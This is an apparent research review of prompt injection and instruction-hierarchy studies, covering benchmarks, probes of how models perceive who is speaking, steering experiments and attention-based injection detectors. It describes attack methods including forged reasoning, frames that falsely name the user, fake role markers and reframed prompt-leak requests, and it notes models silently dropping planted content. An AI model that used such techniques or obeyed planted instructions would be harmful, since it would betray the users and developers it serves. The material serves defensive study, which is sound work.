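The headline figure makes the models look less competent than they are, because a task counts as passed only if every winning rule holds. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.4 got all the style rules right 67.9 percent of the time. With six winning rules per task, a model that got each rule right independently with probability p would get all of them right with probability p⁶, and

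$$p = 0.679^{1/6} \approx 0.94$$

So GPT-5.4 may have handled about 94 percent of the individual rules correctly. The remaining errors are still a problem for an agent that must follow every rule, but they are far fewer than if the model ignored rank more than half the time.

The sensitivity to notation is harder to discount. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost about eight points on the programming tasks when Zhang and colleagues replaced the rank numbers with scores in which the higher one wins, although the order of the rules was the same. All the conflicts in this test occur within a single message and none is an attack, so it measures whether models can reason about a stated ranking, not whether they respect role tags or resist an attacker.

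### Where reasoning models fail

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model missed the developer's rule or misjudged which rule should take priority. To find the first error, Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, used models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The model may fail to identify a relevant instruction, identify the instructions but resolve the conflict wrongly, or reach the right decision in its reasoning and then give an answer that violates it.

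To test the effect of distance, the researchers inserted up to eight harmless exchanges between the system message and the conflicting request. Violations generally increased with the number of exchanges. With no exchanges in between, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly resolved conflicts about form wrongly. In longer conversations, it increasingly failed to mention the developer's rule at all. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, often made the right decision about protected information but then didn't follow it. For example, a system message forbids the model to reveal a code word, and the user asks for the instructions as pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program. The model notes in its reasoning that the answer must not contain the word, but then includes it in the pseudocode. Prompt-leaking experiments in 2022 had already shown that presenting the request as a different task makes a leak more likely.

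The diagnosis is somewhat uncertain because another language model read the reasoning and classified the errors, and, as Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge, written reasoning doesn't necessarily show everything that determines an answer. But one of their experiments doesn't depend on interpreting the written reasoning. A system message instructed Gemma-4-31B-IT to respond only in English, and after some harmless exchanges the user asked it to translate its previous answer into French. The model kept to English in 61.7 percent of cases after one exchange and never after eight. When asked directly whether the request conflicted with its instructions, it answered correctly nearly every time.

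Kariyappa and Suh used this gap between detecting a conflict and acting on it. In one method, a second run of the same model checks the prompt for conflicts while the first run is writing. If it finds one, the first run starts again with a warning. In the other method, the model reviews its finished draft and rewrites it if necessary. On rules about form, the second method removed 81 to 99 percent of violations, depending on the model, but it slowed the typical response to a harmless request by 48 percent, compared with 17 percent for the first method.

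Both methods were weaker against attackers who adapted. For GPT-5.3, checking the prompt cut successful attacks by 45 percent, and reviewing the draft cut them by 30 percent. In almost all the attacks that got past the prompt check, the check had found the conflict, but the model broke the rule despite the warning.

Their formal account also covers the difficulty in the geography worksheet example, where the user's request determines whether a sentence is data or part of the task. If an email asks when a company's next product will be released, an assistant summarising new mail only has to report the question. An assistant replying to new mail also has to check whether the company permits it to share the date.

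### Following the system prompt and resisting tools

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 37 models on conflicts at two places in the hierarchy. In some scenarios the user asks for something the system prompt forbids, and in others a tool result contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's task. The 2,336 scenarios include simulated agents for programming, shopping and health support. The table shows how often some of the models followed the higher-ranked instruction in a conflict.

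| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.7% | 79.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 96.9% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 67.3% | 34.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 64.5% | 7.4% |
| Average of 37 models | 85.4% | 68.6% |

The paper's overall scores range from 98.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 20.5 percent for Qwen 3 235B. More than three quarters of the conflicts involve tools, so the scores mostly reflect the right-hand column. Grok 4.20 followed system prompts about as well as GPT-5.4 but obeyed a planted instruction in roughly one tool result out of three. A developer who tests a model only against users who contradict the system prompt could therefore badly misjudge how it will handle instructions planted in web pages and email.

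Models resisted instructions to take conspicuous actions better than instructions to make small changes to an answer. They refused to close support tickets in bulk in 97.2 percent of cases and to make an unauthorised purchase in 88.1 percent, but they kept out unwanted disclaimers and small changes to the facts only about half the time. McCauley and colleagues think that general safety training may help models resist the conspicuous actions. If so, a good score on dangerous actions partly measures caution about danger, and an attacker who wants only a slightly distorted summary is more likely to succeed.

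The benchmark also compares direct requests for a forbidden word with implied ones, where the user makes an ordinary request that the model would naturally answer with that word. In the generic scenarios, models followed the rule in 88.0 percent of the direct cases and 77.6 percent of the implied ones. Much of this gap may arise because only the direct cases included the most strictly worded system prompts. A later version of the paper compares both kinds of request under the same system prompt wordings, across 32 model configurations, and the gap is under three points (85.8 against 83.1 percent).

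Warnings about untrusted tool text helped some models far more than others. In the later version, Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite both resisted about 31 percent of planted instructions without a warning. With a detailed warning, Grok resisted 88.9 percent and Nova 35.2 percent. Grok apparently could separate the sources but didn't unless told to. The benchmark uses prepared attacks that don't adapt to each model, so even the score of 99.9 percent is weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker. McCauley and colleagues work for HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, but they describe their method in detail and their best scores are not alarming.

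### Resisting an instruction by leaving it out

A model can do well on an injection test by leaving out part of its task. Suppose someone plants a command in the geography worksheet, and the teacher still wants the whole text translated into German. The correct response translates the command like any other sentence. A response that silently skips the command is incomplete, but neither response obeys the attacker, so the attack success rate is zero for both. SecFid, published at ICML 2026, shows that models may resist injections by dropping content they should have processed.

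Some training methods may encourage models to pass over planted text without mentioning it. In a translation example, Wallace and colleagues show their trained model correctly translating an injected command into Spanish. But for web pages, the training target was the answer the model would have given without the planted text. This is reasonable when the user wants a sports result. If the user asks what a page says, or whether it contains anything suspicious, an answer that leaves out the planted text is wrong.

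The later version of *IH-Benchmark* partly checks whether models resist planted instructions by abandoning the user's task. It took 10,000 responses that had resisted an instruction in a tool result and used a language model to judge whether the user also got the requested information. The judge rated 79 percent as fully complete and another 17 percent as substantially complete, so models rarely abandoned the task. But the user in these scenarios usually wants something other than the planted sentence, so a model could leave that sentence out and still be rated as completing the task. A test of resistance therefore also needs tasks in which the suspicious passage is part of the material the model has to use.

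### Putting untrusted text in a tool message

For simple applications, Wallace and colleagues recommend putting the task in the system message and the outside text in the user message instead of joining them. A developer can go one step further with a mock tool call, which presents the text as if a tool had returned it. In a small study of this technique, the tool role sometimes raised the attack success rate, although a developer might expect outside text to be safest there if models rank tool text last.

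The lower average for tools in *IH-Benchmark* is compatible with this result but doesn't confirm it, because the two groups of scenarios differ in their instructions as well as their roles. One possible explanation is that agents learn to act on what tools return. For example, an error message may name the command that fixes the problem, and a useful programming agent will often run it. Another possible explanation is role confusion, in which the model treats text as coming from the source it sounds like, whatever its tag. The study is too small to justify avoiding the tool role in general, but a developer who moves untrusted text there should test the change on the model they are using.

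## The role confusion experiments: how a model decides who is speaking

Training a model to rank instructions by source works only if the model can tell the sources apart. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (from the machine learning conference ICML, 2026), Ye and colleagues argue that current models do this badly. On their theory of role confusion, a model infers where text came from mostly from how it sounds, and much less from its role tag. The sentence about rivers in the geography worksheet has a tool tag but reads like something a teacher would type. If the theory is right, the model processes that sentence largely as it would a real request from the teacher.

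A model could reliably tell who is speaking by finding the most recent genuine role marker and reading the role name that follows it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a two-layer network could do this. But in ordinary training conversations, the style of the text matches its tag, with short requests under user tags and structured data under tool tags. A model that guesses the role from style therefore gets almost every training example right, and training gives it little reason to rely on the tag. The two methods give different answers only when somebody puts user-like text under a different tag, as in an indirect injection.

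### Two ways to resist an injection

Suppose an agent fetches a web page with a hidden command to upload a file of passwords. Ye and colleagues describe two ways the model might resist. With *role perception*, it recognises the command as tool output, which has no authority, and ignores it however it is worded. With *attack memorisation*, it recognises a request for a password file as a trick familiar from its training, so this defence fails against unfamiliar tricks.

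The contrast comes from *The Illusion of Role Separation*, by Wang and colleagues (2025), which asks whether training against injections teaches models to distinguish roles "or merely memorize known triggers". A test with a fixed list of old attacks can't answer this, because a model would pass either way. Ye and colleagues see a sign of memorisation in a study by Nasr and colleagues (2025), in which human attackers who kept adapting broke models that had near-perfect scores on such lists.

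A third explanation is relevance to the user's request. A model asked to summarise a page may ignore a command to upload a file because uploading doesn't help with the summary. It needs neither the tag nor a remembered attack to do this. Ye and colleagues infer memorisation largely by ruling out role perception, so this possibility weakens that inference. It doesn't affect their evidence that models perceive roles poorly, which comes from measurements inside the models.

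### Reading a role from the model's internal states

At each layer, a model holds a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, which it updates from layer to layer. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that tries to read one particular fact from these numbers. To score a role r for the token at position t, it multiplies each number in the hidden state h_t by a learned weight and adds up the results. A softmax, the same operation that produces attention weights, turns the scores into probabilities:

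$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{\,w_r \cdot h_t + b_r}}{\sum_{s} e^{\,w_s \cdot h_t + b_s}}$$

Here w_r is the list of weights for role r, b_r is a constant, and the sum runs over all the roles. The probe is linear because each score is a weighted sum. It can detect a fact that the model stores along a direction in the space of hidden states, but it can't do much computation of its own.

Ye and colleagues trained probes for up to five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They use *Userness* for the probability that a token belongs to the user role, and *Toolness* for the probability that it belongs to the tool role. *CoTness*, after "chain of thought", is the probability that a token belongs to the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

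To train the probes, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, took 250 passages of web text for each model and copied every passage under each role's tags, about 1.28 million tokens in all. The phrase "Beginners BBQ Class!", for example, appears in identical form as system text, user text and so on. Only the tags differ between the copies, so the probe has to learn how a tag affects the hidden states of the words after it. If it were trained on real conversations, where users ask questions, it could score well by detecting questions and reveal nothing about tags. The researchers excluded the tag tokens themselves and used filler text to even out the positions. They accepted a probe only if it could also identify the roles in ordinary conversations, which it had never seen.

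### A conversation about tomatoes

The first demonstration uses a harmless conversation between a beginner who wants to grow tomatoes and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. The conversation contains two questions, the model's reasoning about each, and its answers. The researchers ran it through the model with the correct tags, then with no tags, and finally with everything wrapped in user tags. The table shows how strongly each kind of text registered as its original role.

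| Kind of text | Correct tags | No tags | All under user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, scored as reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The user's questions, scored as user | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Answers, scored as assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The probe was trained only on how tags affect neutral text, yet its readings hardly changed when the tags were removed. Ye and colleagues conclude that a reasoning tag and a reasoning-like style shift the hidden state in the same direction, and that style has the larger effect.

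The condition without tags is weaker evidence than the one with everything under user tags. The probe has no option for "no role", and its probabilities must add up to 1, so even a slight resemblance to reasoning could determine the result if nothing else in the text pointed to a role. With everything under user tags, "user" was the correct answer, yet the probe still assigned the reasoning only 2 percent Userness.

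They then repeated the test with 200 real conversations and four open models. Each model wrote its own replies, so that the assistant text would be in its usual style. They put each whole conversation under a tool tag, which is roughly what an agent receives when a web page contains text that sounds like a user. The table gives the readings for the user's words.

| Model | Userness, user tags | Userness, tool tags | Toolness, tool tags |
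|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness in the middle column stayed between 76 and 88 percent, whereas it would be close to zero if tags determined these readings. Assistant-style text kept its apparent role even more strongly, at 85 to 98 percent.

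The tags did have some effect. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Userness was about 20 times Toolness under the user tag and about four times Toolness under the tool tag. The tool tag reduced the ratio considerably, but the wrong role still scored much higher. Ye and colleagues overstate this result when they write that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space" (the model's hidden states), since their table shows a weak boundary that style overrides.

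### From the readings to successful attacks

A model might misread a role internally and still behave correctly. To test whether the misreading affects behavior, Ye and colleagues inserted an imitation of the model's own reasoning, with the conclusion that a forbidden request was allowed. They tried this on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. Without the forged reasoning, the models complied with at most 4 percent of the requests. With it, they complied with about 60 percent on average. The rate was 17 to 52 percent for the three GPT-5 models and over 80 percent for the other three.

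They also had an agent summarise web pages that contained a hidden command to send out a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded in 0 to 2 percent of attempts, except with gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26 percent. Adding forged reasoning raised success to between 56 and 70 percent, even though the user's request warned the agent about malicious commands in the page.

The forgery's argument mattered little. Forgeries with absurd justifications worked 60 percent of the time, and those with plausible ones worked 63 percent of the time. But rewording the forgeries in plainer language, while keeping their arguments, cut average success from 61 to 10 percent. In gpt-oss-20b, CoTness averaged 79 percent for the original forgeries, 68 percent for the model's genuine reasoning, and 29 percent for the reworded forgeries.

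This is good evidence that style affects compliance, but weaker evidence that it does so by confusing roles, because rewording a passage changes many things at once. A confident, clipped passage might influence a model more than a relaxed one for reasons unrelated to who seems to have written it.

Ye and colleagues next ranked 626 attempts on gpt-oss-20b by the CoTness of the inserted text and split them into quantiles (groups of equal size). The success rate rose from 9 percent in the lowest group to 90 percent in the highest. The probe measures CoTness before the model starts its answer. However, half of the attempts used the original forgeries and half used the reworded ones. The originals had succeeded over 80 percent of the time on this model in the main test, so merely separating the originals from the reworded ones would produce most of the rise.

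The experiment with ordinary injections has a better design because it kept the command the same, word for word, and changed only the text around it. The researchers wrote 212 versions of this surrounding text, called frames. Some attributed the command to the user, some to a tool or the assistant, and some gave no source. Frames that named the user made up 24 percent of the collection but all of the top 5 percent by Userness. A plain statement in the web page about who was speaking could therefore change how the model represented the sentence after it.

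They ran 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, combining random frames with ten Wikipedia articles, and measured Userness on the words of the command alone. Success rose from 2 percent in the lowest group to 70 percent in the highest. A logistic regression separates the effect of Userness from that of the claimed role:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,D_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,D_{\text{tool}}$$

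Here p is the probability of success and U is Userness on a scale from 0 to 1. D_user is 1 if the frame names the user as the source and 0 otherwise, and D_tool does the same for a tool. Both are 0 for a frame that names the assistant, and for such a frame, raising Userness from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the predicted success rate from 28 to 70 percent. So Userness predicts success even among frames that name the same source. But at the same level of Userness, naming the user instead of the assistant also multiplies the odds of success by about 2.3. Either the probe captures only part of the perceived role, or the frames also influence the model in some other way.

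### A warning that barely helped

If a model recognised forged reasoning as user text but gave it too much weight, a warning from a higher-ranked source should help. Ye tried a system prompt that told the model to watch for manipulative user messages, especially those containing forged reasoning. On harmful requests from the ClearHarm dataset, the attack still succeeded 96 percent of the time with gpt-oss-20b, the same rate as without the warning. Success fell from 97 to 92 percent with gpt-oss-120b and from 88 to 83 percent with o4-mini. The models often mentioned the warning in their reasoning but still failed to identify the forged text.

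Ye takes this as a sign that the models misperceive the source of the text, rather than merely breaking the instruction hierarchy. The result fits that view, but the test was informal and Ye didn't report how many requests it used. The result also may not extend to ordinary injections. The detailed warning in *IH-Benchmark* helped Grok 4.20 a great deal, so at least one model could act on the distinction between user and tool text when told to. Ye, commenting online as charlescye, agrees that asking a model to look for injections can help somewhat, but can't tell whether the model then perceives roles better or just spots text that looks suspicious.

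### System text that comes too late

Position can mislead a model about which text is system text. Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations, removed the tags, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, 100 tokens from the start. The prompt registered as only about 5 percent system text, while untagged fragments of conversation at the very beginning registered as close to 100 percent. Even when the system prompt came first, the reading dropped quickly from one token to the next.

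The model probably learned to rely on position for the same reason it learned to rely on style. System text normally comes first, so in training an early position is almost as good a sign of it as the tag. Qin and colleagues (2024) found that models follow long system prompts less reliably. Ye and colleagues suggest that the later instructions lose priority because the model no longer represents them as system text.

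They checked this against behaviour with 160 prompts from Geng and colleagues' study, in which the system message and the user give conflicting instructions. The ratio of system to user readings predicted whether the user's instruction would win with an AUC of 0.74. AUC is the probability that a random case with one outcome scores higher than a random case with the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Prompt length in tokens predicted the outcome with an AUC of only 0.59. An AUC of 0.74 still leaves much unexplained. Ye and colleagues also tested only one model, and they note that developers train the system role in very different ways.

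### Does role confusion cause the injection?

A probe reading can predict whether an injection will succeed without measuring the cause of its success. The injection's wording might raise Userness and separately make the model more willing to comply. Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems professionally by attacking them, raised this objection after repeating the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card and getting results in the same direction as the paper's. He compares the probe to a thermometer, which can show that a patient has a fever, but cooling the thermometer wouldn't cure the patient.

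Mogford tried to settle the question by *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's hidden states while the text stays the same. He used 16 harmful questions, each with a forgery and a reworded forgery. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction changed the CoTness reading but hardly changed how often the forgeries succeeded. With both versions steered to a CoTness of about 0.93, the original forgeries still succeeded in 75 percent of cases and the reworded ones in 25 percent.

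At first this seemed to show that the perceived role made no difference. As a check, Mogford computed the direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones and steered along it, which should have worked however the attack operates. Pushing the reworded forgeries towards success moved the success rate from 25 to 19 percent, and pushing the originals towards refusal moved it from 75 to 62 percent. With only 16 questions, the rate fell by one question in the first case and two in the second. His method couldn't change the model's decision even with a direction made for the purpose, so its failure with the role direction didn't show that the role was irrelevant, and he withdrew the conclusion.

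Steering had been too weak to show anything, so he next tried *activation patching*, which copies hidden states from one run of the model into another. Replacing the states of an original forgery with those of its reworded version cut the forgery's success rate from 75 to 25 percent, but a random change of the same size cut it just as much. Replacing only the part that the role probe reads, amplified until it was large enough to have an effect, also did no better than a random change, so patching was too crude to isolate the cause.

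Mogford mentions two clues against role confusion. The first is that about 95 percent of the difference between the hidden states of original and reworded forgeries lies outside the directions that the probe reads. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the probe reads only a handful of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so 5 percent is far more than a proportional share. Rewording a passage also changes plenty that has nothing to do with roles. The second, stronger clue is that CoTness no longer predicted which forgeries would succeed once he compared only those of the same style.

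Ye largely accepted the analysis. Ye replied that the direction a probe finds measures the model's perception of role, but need not be the direction through which that perception affects the model's behavior. Ye's team had once got promising results from steering, but they turned out not to be robust. Ye also conceded that the experiments with forged reasoning are hard to interpret, and based the causal claim on the 212 frames.

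Ye argues from the correlation between Userness and success that perceived role influences compliance. Success can't have caused Userness, because the probe measures Userness first. A third factor that caused both would have to vary with the real tags when the wording is constant, since that is what the probe learned to detect. It would also have to respond to false claims about the source and influence compliance. Ye can't think of a realistic factor with all three properties that isn't the perceived role or a part of it. Economists use a similar method, called instrumental variables, when they can't control a cause directly but can vary something that affects it.

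The argument is incomplete because it considers only a single internal factor with all three properties, when the frame could affect two separate factors. Naming the user might raise Userness through the model's sense of role, while setting the command apart from the rest of the page might make the model more likely to act on it. The second factor would affect compliance but have nothing to do with real tags. Instrumental variables only work if the instrument has no such second route to the outcome, and the separate effect of naming the user in the regression means there could be one.

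Steering avoids this problem if it works, since the text doesn't change. In July 2026, another group got it to work on the same model. Their starting point was two versions of a web page with the same planted command, one claiming that the command came from the user and the other that it came from a tool. They averaged the hidden states of the command's tokens at layer 11 in each version and subtracted the tool average from the user average. The resulting list of numbers, v, points from tool-like to user-like. They then added it to the hidden states of a tool-labelled command:

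$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, so α sets the size of the push relative to the hidden state. Even with α below one half, a probe three layers later measured a Userness of nearly 1 for the command. As α increased, the command's success rate rose from near 0 to nearly 80 percent. Pushing a user-labelled command in the opposite direction lowered its success rate to nearly 0. A random direction served as a control.

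With 50 attempts at each strength, the margin of error around 80 percent is about 11 points, so chance can't explain the rise. The experiment shows that changing the model's internal state can make this attack work without changing the text, which is much stronger evidence of causation than the correlations. But the direction contains everything that differs between the two versions of the command's hidden states, so it may include more than the perceived role, and the comparison with a random direction doesn't rule that out. The group tested one model and one kind of attack. They didn't try to steer CoTness, so the explanation of forged reasoning remains as uncertain as Mogford left it.

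### Where in the model a role takes effect

A role may also be readable in layers where changing it has no effect. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, gave Qwen-2.5-7B the same command either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarise, with and without quotation marks. A probe could tell the two uses apart with an AUC of 0.92, even when the pairing of quotation marks with each use was the reverse of that in the probe's training data. The researchers then copied only the component of the activations along this role direction from one prompt into another. In layers 8 to 16, this never changed the model's choice of tool. In layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82 to 98 percent of cases, while copying everything else changed it in 4 to 7 percent.

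The second result is less clear than its percentages make it look, because both prompts in each pair were genuine user requests, one about the weather and one for a calculation, and so didn't differ in role. In the later layers, the "role" direction must also carry information about which tool to use. In a separate test that addresses the question more directly, reducing the component along the role direction at layer 24 lowered the success rate of injections from 46 to 26 percent and left accuracy on harmless tasks unchanged.

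*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) found a similar delay in the smaller Qwen3-4B. A probe could detect an attack in the early layers, but interventions before layer 19 almost never changed whether the model complied. Depth can't fully explain Mogford's failure, though, because the July group successfully steered the same model he used at layer 11, between two of the layers he patched. The way they computed the direction and the kind of attack they used probably mattered more.

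### What linear probes can miss

A probe finds the direction that best separates its training examples, and that direction may reflect something other than what the researcher intended. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) shows this with probes that detect attacks. A standard probe on Qwen3-8B flagged 98 percent of harmless passages that looked like attacks, because it was trained only on runs that contained an attack. After the researchers added clean runs and harmless look-alikes to the training data, the rate fell to 6 percent. Ye and colleagues avoided the most obvious version of this mistake by using identical text under every tag.

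Another limitation of the experiments is that the wording of the training passages never suggested a role that conflicted with the tag. Training the probe therefore didn't favor a direction that tracks the tag alone over one that style also affects. The experiments show that style strongly affects the direction the probe reads, but they don't rule out a cleaner record of the tag elsewhere in the model's hidden states, or in a form that no weighted sum can extract. If such a record exists, the problem would be that the model doesn't use it, and training could perhaps teach it to.

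The readings also predicted less well in another study. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) trained similar probes on a Qwen model and a Gemma model, using 630 documents, and measured how strongly untrusted text registered as system text. The AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model and the comparison. The paper calls this version of the test exploratory. The test also isn't a direct check of the agent experiment, because it put the untrusted text in user messages instead of tool results.

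### Larger and newer models

Ye and colleagues probed four open models with about 20 to 120 billion parameters. Probing requires access to hidden states, which companies don't provide for their closed models, so outside researchers can only study their behavior. Ye and colleagues report that newer closed frontier models now mostly resist forged reasoning, but apparently by learning to distrust their own reasoning, with remarks such as "this doesn't sound like my thinking". They consider this a safety problem in itself. People who monitor a model by reading its reasoning need the model to act on what it has written, and a model trained to doubt that text may do so less consistently. Ye describes this as a suspicion based on anecdotes, and no experiment has yet measured the effect.

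Edelman and colleagues tested current models with a different imitation, which combined text phrased like a user's request with fake role markers that the software treats as ordinary characters. Some models refuse malicious tasks whoever asks, so the researchers first measured how often each model carried out such tasks for the real user. In simulated office work, Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6 percent of the malicious tasks when they came from the user and 29.7 percent when they came from a tool result. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 49.8 and 47.8 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished more between the two sources, with 34.8 percent for the user and 22.0 percent for the tool result. When the planted tasks were harmless errands a user might request, the attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against every model tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5 percent.

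These conditions favoured the attacker, because the simulated tools passed on every character unchanged, while real software can remove or alter anything that resembles a role marker. Even so, the results suggest that role confusion is not limited to small open models.

Edelman and colleagues gave models conversations with misleading cues and asked who had sent a certain passage. Imitated style misled the models even without fake markers, and so did fake markers around random text that suggested no role. Some models depended more on style and others more on structure. How a passage sounds is therefore only part of what a model uses to decide who is speaking. Ye and colleagues had already found that position and plain claims about the source matter too.

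Edelman and colleagues found that training a small artificial model to resist imitated content made it rely more on structure, which left it more vulnerable to fake markers. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B to resist imitated content also failed to protect it against fake markers.

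## Attention during an injection: measuring the shift and reversing it

Researchers can measure a model's attention weights during an injection, as well as the hidden states used in role probes. If a planted command gets a model to drop the user's task, the weights may shift from the user's instruction to the command. A defender could use this shift to detect the injection, or try to reverse the shift.

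### The focus score

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, turned this idea into a detector. They examined Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, at the point where it computes the first token of its answer. At that point the last token of the prompt can draw on everything before it. For a head h in layer l, the attention to the instruction is the sum of the weights on the instruction's tokens:

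$$\mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}(I) = \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i^{l,h}$$

Here, I is the set of tokens in the instruction and α_i is the weight on token i. On clean inputs, some heads gave the instruction a large share of their attention. When the accompanying text contained an injection, those heads shifted attention from the instruction to the injected command, which Hung and colleagues call the *distraction effect*. Among the kinds of attack they compared, those with higher success rates left less attention on the instruction.

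Most heads don't show the effect clearly, so the method first has to find the ones that do. The researchers had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made an attacked copy of each by adding a very simple injection. For every head, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the attention to the instruction, once for the clean sentences (N) and once for the attacked ones (A). A head counts as important if

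$$(\mu_N - k\sigma_N) - (\mu_A + k\sigma_A) > 0$$

with k = 4. There must still be a gap between the two groups after each mean has moved four standard deviations towards the other. Suppose a head averages 0.60 on clean sentences and 0.20 on attacked ones. With standard deviations of 0.04, the shifted means are 0.44 and 0.36, and the head passes. With standard deviations of 0.06, they are 0.36 and 0.44, and it fails.

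In Llama3-8B the rule kept about 0.3 percent of the heads, or roughly three out of 1,024. The *focus score* is the average attention to the instruction over the set H of important heads:

$$FS = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{(l,h) \in H} \mathrm{Attn}^{l,h}(I)$$

Suppose three important heads give the instruction 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 of their attention on a clean input, for a focus score of 0.50. On an input with an injection, they give it 0.20, 0.10 and 0.15, for a score of 0.15. If the developer sets a threshold of 0.30, the software accepts the first input and rejects the second before the model generates any text. The model computes these weights anyway, so the check adds almost no computation.

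Hung and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using two datasets. Open-Prompt-Injection adds attacks to language tasks such as grammar correction and spam detection. The other dataset is a public collection from the software company deepset. The table gives each detector's AUC for telling injections from clean inputs, where 1 is perfect. Ranges show the spread across the five models.

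| Detector | Open-Prompt-Injection | deepset |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Protect AI's text classifier | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Meta's Prompt-Guard, also a text classifier | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Asking the model whether the text is safe | 0.52–0.75 | 0.49–0.92 |
| Checking whether the model still repeats a secret key | 0.27–0.99 | 0.45–0.70 |

The choice of heads matters. On the deepset data, Llama3-8B's AUC was 0.986 with the selected heads and 0.821 with all of them. Like role probes, the method requires access to the model's internals.

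A developer also can't tell from an AUC near 1 where to put the threshold. In another application, clean inputs might have focus scores around 0.28 and attacked ones around 0.10. The AUC would still be perfect, but a threshold of 0.30 would reject nearly every clean input. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) cautions against judging detectors by AUC alone for similar reasons. It also reports that detectors can perform much worse when the attack adapts to them, and its main example is an attack on Attention Tracker. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) examines whether the heads and the threshold carry over to agents, and proposes a trained classifier in place of the single threshold. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google tested an attention tracker on multi-turn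 conversations and automatically generated attacks, using a stricter measure, the highest false-alarm rate on any single piece of harmless content. This measure would reveal a threshold that works on average but fails on a particular piece of content.

### Injections that are present but fail

A detector that rejects every injection also rejects those that the model would have ignored. The user then loses the translation or summary they asked for, with no benefit. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks both whether an input contains an injection and whether the model is about to follow it.

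For each head, they compute the instruction's share of the attention that goes to either the instruction or the data:

$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}}}$$

S_ins is the attention to the developer's instruction, and S_data is the attention to the outside text. The ratio ρ leaves out role markers and other formatting tokens. If a head gives 0.10 to the instruction, 0.40 to the data and the rest to markers, ρ is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40) = 0.2. (The paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Two linear probes then use the ratios from all heads. The *existence probe* learns to separate clean inputs from attacked ones. The *breach probe* learns only from attacked inputs, labeled by whether the model followed the injection. BASIS rejects an input only if both probes give a high enough probability.

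Qin and colleagues attacked a sentiment classification task on Qwen3-8B, using six prompt templates of increasing strength. Even with the weakest template and no defence, 322 of the 500 injections failed. Attention Tracker rejected all 322 of these inputs. BASIS rejected about 40 of them (12.4 percent), but it let through eight injections that succeeded. With the two strongest templates, all 500 injections failed, so every rejection by a detector was unnecessary.

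Knowing that an injection is present helps fairly little in predicting whether it will work. Across six models and four tasks, the existence probe's score predicted success with an AUC of 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the breach probe. Detecting presence was almost trivial on these data, with both BASIS and Attention Tracker averaging an AUC of 1.000 on every model.

The existence probe used only about ten heads per task in Qwen3-8B, while the breach probe usually used 100 to 300. Qin and colleagues conclude that detecting an injection and being hijacked by one are separate internal phenomena. The head counts overstate the contrast, because the researchers penalized the number of heads much more strongly in the existence probe (a penalty of 1,200, against 20 for the breach probe). Their tests with other penalties support a more modest version of the claim. A few heads were enough to detect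 perfectly whether an injection was present, but predictions of whether it would succeed got gradually worse as the probe used fewer heads.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Attention Tracker rated successful attacks as more suspicious than failed ones on both a Qwen and a Gemma model, and detected the successful ones with AUCs of 0.949 and 0.887. Two detectors built to recognise injections or attack-related concepts were better at finding failed attacks. Attention Tracker's focus score therefore carries some information about whether an injection succeeds, not just whether one is present, though a probe trained to detect success carries more.

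Templates resisted injection mostly because they restated the task after the outside text and added an explicit safety rule. Delimiters and separate roles did not help reliably. Stronger templates helped large models most. The breach probe's average estimate of how often Qwen3-32B would resist rose from 21 percent with the weakest template to 84 percent with the strongest, while the estimate for Qwen3-0.6B rose only from 42 to 52 percent. This fits the explanation that a capable model follows whatever instruction stands out, whether it comes from the attacker or the developer.

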